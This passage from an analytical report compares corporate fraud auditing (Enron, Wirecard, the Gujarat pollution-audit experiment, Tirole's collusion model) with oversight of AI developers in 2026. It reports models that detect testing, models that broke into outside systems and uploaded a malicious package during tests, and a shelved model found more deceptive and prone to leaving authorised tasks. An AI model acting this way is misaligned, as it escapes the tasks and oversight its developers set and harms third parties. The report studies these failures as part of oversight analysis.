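If hidden fraud is this common, even modestly better checking could pay for itself. Dyck and colleagues estimated that fraud cost shareholders $254 billion in 2004 and that complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act cost companies about $20 billion a year. The Act would cover its costs if it reduced the share of companies committing fraud from 10% to 9%. They did not test whether it had done so, and their estimate of the cost of undetected fraud in particular is little more than an educated guess.

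### Chief executives and the people they appoint

Fraud in company accounts usually involves the people at the top. In *Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, a study commissioned by COSO, Beasley, Carcello and colleagues (2010) examined 347 companies that the SEC accused of such fraud in enforcement documents from 1998 to 2007. The SEC named the chief executive in 72% of cases and the chief financial officer in 65%. It named at least one of them in 89%, so it named both in about half.

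The SEC named these executives as having some level of involvement, which is weaker than proven guilt. Prosecutors had charged about a fifth of the chief executives within two years of the SEC's last enforcement document, and courts had convicted about two-thirds of those charged. The SEC also has limited resources and may prefer cases it expects to win, so the 89% may not hold for fraud in general. But the figure is high enough to suggest that controls on junior staff would not have prevented most of these frauds.

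Nearly all the companies had received a clean audit opinion on their last set of false accounts, partly because a company whose auditor had forced a correction in time would not have been in the sample. Beasley and colleagues learned more by comparing the accused companies with similar companies that the SEC had not accused. Of the accused companies, 26% had changed auditors, compared with 12% of the others. The boards of the two groups were much the same, and in both the average audit committee had about three members and met about four times a year.

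Who appointed whom may be more informative than the size of a committee. Khanna, Kim and Lu studied 2,736 American companies from 1996 to 2006 in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud* (2015). The sample included 309 fraud cases that named the chief executive. For each year they calculated what fraction of the four other top executives, and what fraction of the directors, had taken up their posts under the current chief executive.

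Companies where a larger share of top executives and directors had been appointed during the current chief executive's tenure were more likely to commit fraud and less likely to be caught. Their frauds also took longer to detect, and their chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs afterwards. Khanna and colleagues suggest that people who owe their position to a chief executive are more willing to go along with wrongdoing or keep quiet about it. At Theranos, for instance, Balwani's dermatologist became the laboratory director.

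Researchers can't observe frauds that nobody caught, so Khanna and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates the chance of committing fraud and the chance of detection separately. The model needs assumptions about what affects one and not the other. Cause and effect could also be reversed, because a chief executive who already plans a fraud may choose pliable colleagues. *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Frauds* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) reports that the link remained when the researchers used the deaths of executives and directors, which create vacancies that the chief executive did not plan. They also allowed for how long the chief executive had been in office, since anyone who stays long enough will have appointed most of their colleagues.

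Khanna and colleagues found no significant effect from having attended the same university, worked at the same company or belonged to the same club. But another study, summarised on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2010), found that fraud was less likely where the chief executive and directors had previously worked together and more likely where they shared an educational or social background. The link with shared backgrounds disappeared after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Rules on directors' independence mostly concern money and family ties, so a board can satisfy them even if the chief executive helped choose every member.

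## Models and experiments on what makes an auditor report honestly

Economists have used simple models of who gains from cheating to study what would happen if auditors were paid differently or inspections were more frequent, which case histories and samples of exposed frauds cannot show. In the Indian state of Gujarat, they also worked with a regulator to change auditors' incentives at some factories but not others.

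### When inspection deters a leader

Suppose a company's leader can hide something from an inspector. The leader gains G if the evasion succeeds and loses F, through fines, prison and a ruined career, if it fails. An inspection takes place with probability q and detects the evasion with probability d, so the overall chance of detection is qd. On average, evasion earns the leader

(1 − qd)G − qdF

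A leader who cares only about this average will stay honest if it is negative, that is, if

qd(G + F) > G

If a leader gains $100 million (G) from undetected evasion and loses $300 million (F) when caught, deterring the leader requires a chance of detection above G/(G + F), which is 25%. If an inspection detects half of all evasions, inspecting slightly more than half of companies is enough. If it detects only 20%, a leader who is certain to face an inspection still expects to gain $20 million, because an 80% chance of gaining $100 million outweighs a 20% chance of losing $300 million. When the share of evasions that an inspection detects (d) is below G/(G + F), no frequency of inspection will deter the leader.

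Inspecting the same company repeatedly helps only if a later inspection could catch what the first one missed. Volkswagen's cars could have passed the standard laboratory test any number of times. A heavier penalty might work instead, and in this example a loss of more than $400 million would be enough. But one person can lose only so much, and many of the executives in the five cases never received a prison sentence.

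### Several checks that share one source

Most large companies have several checkers. Suppose three of them each have a 20% chance of detecting the evasion. If they use separate sources and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If all three rely on the same forged letter, and it fools either all of them or none, that chance is 80%, the same as with one checker.

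| Checks on the company | Chance of detection | Leader's average gain from evasion |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 20% | $20 million |
| Three checks that share one forged source | 20% | $20 million |
| Two checks with separate sources | 36% | −$44 million |
| Three checks with separate sources | 49% | −$95 million |

Two separate checks deter the leader in this example, while a hundred that share a source do not. Real checkers are usually partly independent, since a careful auditor may spot a flaw in a letter that a director would miss. Even so, a regulator often gains more from one source the leaders do not control than from another firm that reads the same documents.

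### Collusion between the checker and the checked

The inspectors in this model report whatever they find. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, modeled what happens when they might not, and developed the model further in 1986. A principal hires a supervisor to find out what an agent is doing. In one of Tirole's examples, a production engineer inspects a sample of a worker's output and tells the owner how many pieces are faulty, but the owner cannot check the engineer's report.

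If the owner can see every payment between the worker and the engineer, the owner can easily get the truth by paying the engineer a fixed wage, which gives the engineer no reason to lie. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, both gain when the engineer reports few faults and they share the benefit. Tirole concluded that in this extreme case the supervisor, here the engineer, is "completely useless" and the owner would do better not to hire one.

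The owner could try to outbid the worker. If a bad report costs the worker $500, the worker will pay the engineer up to $500 for a good one, so the owner would have to offer the engineer more than $500 for each bad report. This gets expensive as the stakes rise, and it also tempts the engineer to invent faults.

Tirole thought that most hidden rewards are not money, because a payment is too easy to recognise as a bribe. Workers can reward a lenient foreman by not striking or complaining. A defence contractor can hire the civil servant who used to oversee it and say that it wanted his talent. Tirole's evidence that supervisors do collude came from sociologists' case studies and what he called casual observation, so he showed how collusion could defeat supervision but not how often it does. When the audited company pays the auditor, it does not have to hide the reward, because it can renew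 the auditor's contract.

A supervisor can also collude without filing a false report, by accepting a reward to stop looking. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extended Tirole's model to cover this case. Such collusion would be harder to prove, because the supervisor's report contains nothing he knows to be false.

Tirole's main remedy was to keep relationships between supervisors and agents short. The worker knows what the engineer saw and can tell whether he kept their bargain, while the owner may need years to work out whose side the engineer is on. Tirole also suggested independent auditors and consultants, but warned that someone then has to watch them. If some evidence of the true quality eventually emerges, the owner can also make the engineer's pay depend on how well his reports match it.

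### An experiment with 473 factories

Gujarat has required audits of heavily polluting plants since 1996. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and send the results to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while doing the work properly at a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

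Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator. They studied all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that needed this kind of audit, most of them textile factories. They picked 233 at random and changed four things there:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
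2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. This is a back-check: a second, independent measurement of something an auditor has already reported, made to test the auditor.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

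The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also did back-checks at some of these plants. The auditors did not know this might happen, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty under the two sets of rules.

Auditors working under the old rules reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates (the soot and dust in chimney gases), but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. An auditor inventing a reading has good reason to choose one in that range, because the plant passes without looking suspiciously clean.

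Across all pollutants, 56% of the back-check readings at these plants were within the limits, but the auditors' figure was 29 percentage points higher. Under the new rules, that gap shrank by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued. For particulates, 39% of the auditors' readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Over the whole experiment, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules. The improvement therefore did not depend on attracting more honest firms. A comparison of these firms' readings with the back-checks also suggested more accurate reporting under the new rules, but the results were too imprecise to be conclusive.

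### Less pollution at the dirtiest plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new rules polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. Their air pollution was only slightly lower, and that difference could have been due to chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the overall difference, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues had other evidence that the extreme readings were genuine.

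The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the ones furthest above them. The way the regulator punished plants probably explains this. The regulator rarely issued a closure warning or cut off the electricity when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but it chose one of these penalties over 70% of the time when a plant was at more than ten times the limit. Accurate reports changed behaviour where the owners had reason to expect a severe penalty.

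The researchers tentatively estimated the benefits of the new rules at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. The cost estimate includes only part of what plants spend on reducing pollution, so the true net benefit may be smaller.

### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment introduced random assignment, payment from the pool, the higher fee and the back-checks together because the sample was too small to test each one separately. It therefore cannot show how much each contributed, or whether any would work alone. Duflo and colleagues expected the measures to depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would attract clients even with some back-checks. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take the higher fee without doing more work, or share the fee with the plant.

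Accuracy pay began a year later, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. Auditors' readings at the plants under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay started. This suggests that it made auditors more honest. But it started for everyone in that group at the same time, so the estimate assumes that nothing else changed then.

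Gujarat's old rules already limited how long an auditor could stay and threatened dishonest auditors with the loss of their licence, yet false reports were routine. These rules helped little because the plant chose each new auditor and nobody repeated the auditors' measurements. Proposals for auditing AI developers include payment rules similar to Gujarat's new ones, but those were only part of what changed there.

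### Auditors who believe their own reports

Unlike an auditor who knowingly invents a chimney reading, one who approves a client's optimistic estimate may believe it. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that conflicts of interest compromise professionals gradually, through a process they call "moral seduction", and that professionals often do not realise how far they have been compromised.

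In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) compared the public and private judgments of people with a conflict of interest. Being affiliated with an interested party easily swayed participants' judgments, even when they had a clear incentive to be objective. Their private judgments were consistent with their public ones, so they seem to have believed what they said rather than only trying to please that party.

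This matters for deterrence, because people who think they are being honest see nothing they need to change, however large the penalty. According to Management And Accounting Web's summary of a 2002 article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, stricter accounting standards are also unlikely to help much, because people need very little ambiguity to reach a biased judgment. Disclosing a conflict of interest to investors might even make the auditor more biased.

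Volunteers in an experiment have much less to lose than a partner who signs a large company's accounts. A partner's training might reduce unconscious bias, but years of working with one client might make it worse. The bias also only matters where an auditor has to use judgement. It could easily affect an auditor's view of Enron's ten-year gas contracts, which had no market price. Whether a bank account holds €1.9 billion is not a matter of estimation, although an auditor might sincerely decide that a trustee's letter was good enough evidence that it did.

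Duflo and colleagues saw their experiment partly as a test of whether an auditor's ties to a client can persist when incentives change. The auditors became more honest, but they were measuring pollutants with standard equipment, which leaves little room for self-deception, so the experiment is better evidence about deliberate false reporting than about bias. Having someone other than the client choose and pay the auditor should reduce both, since it removes much of the reason for taking the client's side.

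### Public inspection of audit firms

The PCAOB, which Congress created after Enron's collapse, began inspecting audit firms on different dates, and companies' financial years end in different months. Some companies' accounts therefore came under the new system before others'. No one has randomly assigned auditors to America's largest companies, but Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used these timing differences to separate the effect of public oversight from everything else that changed after the scandals.

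They looked at how strongly share prices reacted to news about profits. If investors doubt a company's figures, an unexpectedly high profit should not move the price very much. After public oversight began, investors reacted more strongly to such news. They also traded more when companies filed their annual reports, which suggests they found the reports more informative.

This is good evidence that oversight made accounts more credible to investors, who had money at stake. It is weaker evidence that oversight made the accounts more honest, because investors can believe false accounts, as they did for years with Wirecard. It also does not show whether inspections stop a chief executive who is determined to deceive the auditor. Audit firms may also learn in advance which audits the inspectors will examine, as KPMG did.

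### Does changing the auditor help?

Tirole's argument about long relationships also supports making companies change auditors. The argument against it is that a new auditor knows less about the business. Duflo and colleagues themselves suggested that financial auditors might need assignments of more than a year, because learning a client's books is costly.

American and European regulators have different rules on auditor rotation. The United States requires the lead partner to leave the account after five years, but its regulators decided against making companies change audit firms as well, according to *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* (Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio, 2021). The European Union requires both. Under rules published in 2014, listed companies, banks and insurers must change firms after ten years, as FM magazine's *Mandatory audit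 firm rotation rules published in EU* (2014) reports. Companies can extend this to 20 years if they invite other firms to bid for the work, or to 24 if two firms audit them jointly. A dishonest chief executive could spend a whole career with one audit firm under those limits.

Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, examined the key audit matters in European auditors' reports, which are the issues that needed most of the auditors' attention. The evidence suggests that a new firm takes a fresh look at a company, whether or not the law forced the change. A new partner from the same firm seems to make less difference, perhaps because firms standardise their work and replace the team gradually. This favours the European rule over the American one. But a new firm may report different issues without catching more fraud. Federsel also describes the wider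 research on rotation as inconclusive.

ECMI's *Study on the Audit Directive* found that the European reform had made auditors more independent but had not increased competition as intended. The four largest firms kept a very high share of the market, so a company that has to change auditors may have only a few realistic choices. Audit committee members said rotation had improved audit quality, and auditors agreed to a lesser extent, but both groups were judging work they were partly responsible for.

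The forced change of auditor at Arthur Andersen's former clients exposed far more misconduct than ordinary checks did elsewhere, but it happened during the alarm that followed Enron's collapse. A routine change every ten years would cause much less alarm.

### Leaders with more at stake

The plants in the Gujarat experiment were small or medium-sized, each with less than about $2 million of capital. A pay difference of 17,500 rupees ($350) between the best-paid and worst-paid auditors seems to have been enough to affect what they reported. A chief executive with billions of dollars at stake could offer an auditor far more, perhaps as a job or a consulting contract several years later. The executive would also have reason to corrupt the back-checkers. Duflo and colleagues warned that even in Gujarat, back-checkers might collude with auditors if the system ran for longer than two years.

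Incentives seem to matter in finance too. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose. So changing who pays financial auditors would probably reduce some misreporting, though nobody can say by how much.

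A larger difference is that many of Gujarat's auditors were lying, whereas EY at Wirecard and the inspectors at Theranos were working from false or incomplete evidence. Better pay might have made EY and the inspectors more persistent, but they still would not have known what the companies were hiding. Gujarat's back-checks worked because the colleges could measure the pollution for themselves. If a plant had been able to recognise visitors with measuring equipment and clean its exhaust only during their visits, the auditor and the back-checker would have reported the same false result.

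Deterrence also gets harder as the potential gain grows. If the leader in the inspection model stands to gain $3 billion instead of $100 million, and would still lose $300 million if caught, the chance of detection has to exceed 91% to deter the leader. Even the three separate checks in the table would fall well short of that.

The model also assumes that a leader who stays honest loses nothing. That may be true before a fraud begins, but a leader who is already hiding one may lose everything by stopping. If telling the truth would cost the leader $200 million, and the original gain and loss stay the same, the chance of detection has to exceed 75%, instead of 25%, to make honesty the better choice. If telling the truth would cost $300 million, as much as getting caught, no inspection can deter the leader, though it can still expose the fraud.

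## How AI developers are checked at the end of 2026

No American law in force in December 2026 requires an AI developer to let an independent auditor examine its safety work, whereas Gujarat required its most polluting factories to undergo audits. Some developers invite outside assessors anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic have standing relationships with several, while Meta, Mistral and xAI have been less consistent, according to Brundage and colleagues.

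### What outside assessors get

Brundage and colleagues surveyed these arrangements as they stood at the end of 2025. Where no published source existed, they relied on their own experience. They distinguish four kinds of access:

| Access | What the assessor can examine | Availability at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to the assessor's questions | Usual |
| Grey-box | Also some of its workings, such as the reasoning it writes out before answering | A few limited trials |
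| White-box | Also its design and its weights, the numbers it learned in training | Very rare |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, internal documents, versions without safety restrictions | Very limited |

One advantage of black-box access is that an assessor with an ordinary customer account doesn't have to tell the developer about the test, just as the West Virginia researchers didn't need Volkswagen's help to drive its cars. But an assessor who sees only the model's answers can't find out what the developer's own tests revealed. Even the deepest trials included only limited internal documents, a single staff interview and some private assurances from the company about particular facts. An auditor would normally want to check such assurances rather than rely on them.

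Assessors also rarely get more than a few weeks, and often only days, whereas KPMG's inconclusive investigation of Wirecard took six months. Developers have sometimes updated a model during an evaluation or switched users to a weaker version when their servers were busy, so an assessor may not know which model it tested. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. Developers often decline to rule out training on an assessor's questions, so a later model might do well because it was trained on them.

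Developers and assessors negotiate each contract privately, and regulators seldom see its terms on scope, access or the right to publish. The public mostly learns the results from a system card, a document the developer publishes about its model. Some cards don't name the assessor or explain the methods. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without saying who did them, so readers can't ask the assessor whether the summary is fair.

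A developer that dislikes a report can choose not to invite the assessor back. Tirole's worker had to reward the engineer secretly, but a developer could choose a friendlier assessor without anyone noticing anything improper. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may therefore feel pressure to soften their findings.

Under a better arrangement, Anthropic let METR, a non-profit evaluator, review the evidence behind a report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. METR also read an unredacted version of a safety document, so it could tell the public whether the company's redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues consider the review among the first to reach the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels.

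Most assessments cover the model, not the company. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a developer's safety culture. They also found that developers' claims about their safeguards were often too vague to verify. By contrast, Wirecard's claims that particular banks held particular sums were specific enough to disprove.

The field is also small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of these models. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the largest bodies, has about £66 million a year to cover the whole industry, while Enron alone paid its auditor, Andersen, $52 million in 2000. More money would not solve every problem, because designing tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know is still notoriously hard, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party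 AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of checks, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes. Enron had something similar to each of them on paper:

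| Layer in the accord | What Enron had | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended | Two senior officers had to approve every LJM deal | They did not check whether the terms were fair |
| An internal team that tests those controls | Internal auditing, much of it by Andersen | Andersen was partly checking its own work |
| An independent external auditor | Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms | It had doubts but approved the accounts |
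| An independent committee of directors | An audit committee chaired by a former accounting professor | It spent at most half an hour on its first yearly review of the deals |

The accord improves on Enron's arrangements in one way, because the internal team is separate from the external auditor and both report to the directors' committee, which must make sure that managers fix the problems they find. But Enron was subject to securities law and to a regulator that could issue subpoenas, and Andersen had detailed accounting standards to apply. AI auditors have no comparable standard for deciding when a model is safe. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to write standards, so they will help set the requirements for their own audits.

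Each company will also hire its own auditor. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and no body like the PCAOB to inspect the auditors.

At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed on dates. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, took part. By 31 December each company is supposed to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

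The order of these dates is a little odd, because the companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors might test them against. At their January meeting, the directors will probably have to rely on managers and the new internal team, because an auditor hired in late December will have finished little by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

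A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", but that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The accord mentions possible future laws. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the companies as having already accepted responsibility for safety. The signatures do make it easier for journalists and Congress to embarrass a company that breaks its word.

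### What the law requires

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws on frontier models. The main duties in the state laws apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three state laws.

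| Law | When it applies | Who picks the auditor | What outsiders can inspect | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | It requires no audit | Published safety plans and model reports; the state also gets incident reports, normally within 15 days | $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | It requires no audit | Much the same, but with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
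| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | The developer | The auditor sees whatever it reasonably needs; the state and the public see a redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | The European Commission, for its own evaluations | The model itself, including its source code if the Commission asks for it | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

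California relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while giving government bodies some power to verify what the companies say. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) supports this approach because the companies have much of the expertise and rigid rules could soon become outdated. That paper also illustrates how few independent experts there are, as one of its contributors has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers OpenAI. Neither move was improper, but Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers.

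Illinois goes further by requiring an annual audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The developer chooses and pays the auditor but cannot make the payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. These rules forbid an obvious bribe, but they do not stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor the following year, and nobody has to repeat the auditor's tests. Gujarat's old system had similar weaknesses.

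The auditor in Illinois checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which mostly means whether it follows the safety plan it wrote for itself, so a developer with a weak plan could pass. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may insist that they be read on its premises and forbid notes or copies. This protects trade secrets, but it could leave the auditor with few working papers for anyone to review later. The Bundestag's expert was able to criticise EY's audits because EY had kept its papers.

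State officials may see less than the auditor does. The developer sends them a redacted report. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a May version of the bill, officials could ask for access but would still receive a redacted copy. The amendment also barred developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

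Illinois also protects employees who warn the authorities about serious dangers, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. But the law covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, so a programmer who happened to find a false test result might not be protected.

The fines are small. A $3 million fine is roughly 0.0002% of the valuation of about $1.4 trillion at which OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment in September. In the inspection model, a leader who stood to gain $100 million from evasion and lose only $3 million would need to face a 97% chance of detection to be deterred. A developer caught lying would also lose customers and perhaps face lawsuits, so its total losses would be higher, but the fine would be a small part of them.

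The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A company with €50 billion in turnover could face a fine of €1.5 billion. The Commission can appoint independent experts itself, which avoids the problem of developers paying their own auditors. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice must also arrange their own outside evaluations, provided they can find qualified assessors. Meta had not signed as of January 2026. The Commission may soon use its powers, since Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI.

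Congress has not passed a comparable law. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require the largest developers to submit their models to independent audits. OpenAI's head of global affairs endorsed the audit requirement in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Two weeks later Duball described Congress as at an impasse and reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

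States have also begun to regulate the auditors. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, California has created a register of AI auditors and barred anyone not on it from offering AI audits. A second California law requires a state agency to convene working groups to set standards for AI auditors. Virginia is studying whether to license them. The Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, compares AI auditors to accounting firms and says that a single fraud can destroy an auditor, as happened to Andersen. However, EY survived the fraud at Wirecard, whose accounts it had audited.

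### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had more formal independence than Enron's. A non-profit controlled the company, and the independent directors owned no shares in it and could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November 2023 the board removed Sam Altman. It said that he had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples.

More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The new directors had the law firm WilmerHale review the events. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the company's finances. The firm concluded that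 his conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot assess the evidence.

Some of that evidence came out in October 2025, when Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted for the dismissal, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request. It accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever acknowledged that he had not checked some of the claims with the people involved. The directors therefore had more evidence than they had disclosed, but much of it was second-hand.

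This testimony shows that directors can doubt what a chief executive tells them, have the legal power to remove him, and still fail to keep him out. It does not show fraud. Altman, unlike Holmes, did not hold a majority of the votes and relied on employees and investors who wanted him back. The directors might have kept more support if they had explained their reasons, though many employees also had money at stake in the company. A board committee set up under the accord could face the same difficulty if it tried to overrule a popular chief executive.

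### Disclosures from 2026 and a shelved model

In 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Anthropic reported four cases, and Meta and OpenAI also reported incidents. The best-known case involved OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Anthropic gave its account in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

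Nothing in these disclosures shows that a company deceived an auditor or a regulator. The AI companies published embarrassing information, which Enron and Wirecard avoided doing for as long as they could. The AI companies may also have disclosed more than the new state laws would require. Illinois requires a report if, for example, a loss of control over a model injures someone, or a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If a model broke into another company's server and neither of these things happened, its developer would probably not have to report it unless the damage exceeded $1 billion.

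But outsiders still depend on the developers for most of the details, and they can't tell how many other incidents occurred. An organisation whose systems a model enters may have its own records of the intrusion, which gives the developer a reason to be honest about it. If an incident stays inside the developer's own network, there may be no outside records of it.

Company emails provided some independent evidence about OpenAI. According to Duball, the *New York Times* reported on 29 September that staff had raised concerns about the security of model testing months before the Hugging Face incident, and that executives had pressed for faster tests. If the report is right, this resembles the unheeded internal warnings at Boeing. The emails as reported do not show that OpenAI hid the warnings from a regulator. A class action over the incident may bring out more documents.

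OpenAI's own tests stopped at least one release. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

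Shelving a finished model is expensive, so the decision is evidence that OpenAI's internal controls can override its commercial plans. However, OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided what to do about the result. The public can't tell from one shelved model whether OpenAI has released others that failed similar tests. An outside auditor could find out by comparing OpenAI's complete test records with its list of releases, if OpenAI shared those records.

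## What changes when AI does the employees' work

OpenAI's staff ran the tests that led the company to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, so an investigator could ask them about other failed tests. Investigators of the earlier cases learned a good deal from employees, because leaders needed employees to carry out the misconduct. At Volkswagen, engineers adapted the software that recognised emissions tests, and another employee later told California's regulator, despite instructions not to, that some cars behaved differently in tests.

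If AI systems do this kind of work, leaders may need fewer people to help them deceive an auditor, and the auditor will have fewer people to ask.

### How much of their own work AI developers have automated

Anthropic and OpenAI now hand much of their research and engineering to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised (Huamani, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, 2026). About 90% of the research and development involved some collaboration with Claude, and roughly 30,000 agents were at work. Claude also writes about 90% of Anthropic's code (Europa Press, *Claude ya escribe el 90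 % del código de Anthropic*, 2026).

OpenAI estimates that in October its agents worked without human intervention to complete 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35% (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). The median respondent in an OpenAI survey of 101 people would hypothetically have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

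People still make the important decisions. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that staff set the research priorities and decide whether to release a system, and that high-level planning made up very little of what agents produced. Over the previous six months, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

These figures show roughly how much work agents do, but they are a poor guide to how many people a dishonest leader would need. Anthropic's index relies partly on ratings by Claude itself. OpenAI's researchers changed the mix of tasks they delegated, which may explain some of the improvement. Both companies measured research and engineering, so the figures leave out the finance and legal staff who prepare accounts or answer regulators. The figures also don't measure how many employees would have to cooperate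 to hide a failed safety test, or whether an agent would help a manager hide one.

### Obedient systems in place of staff

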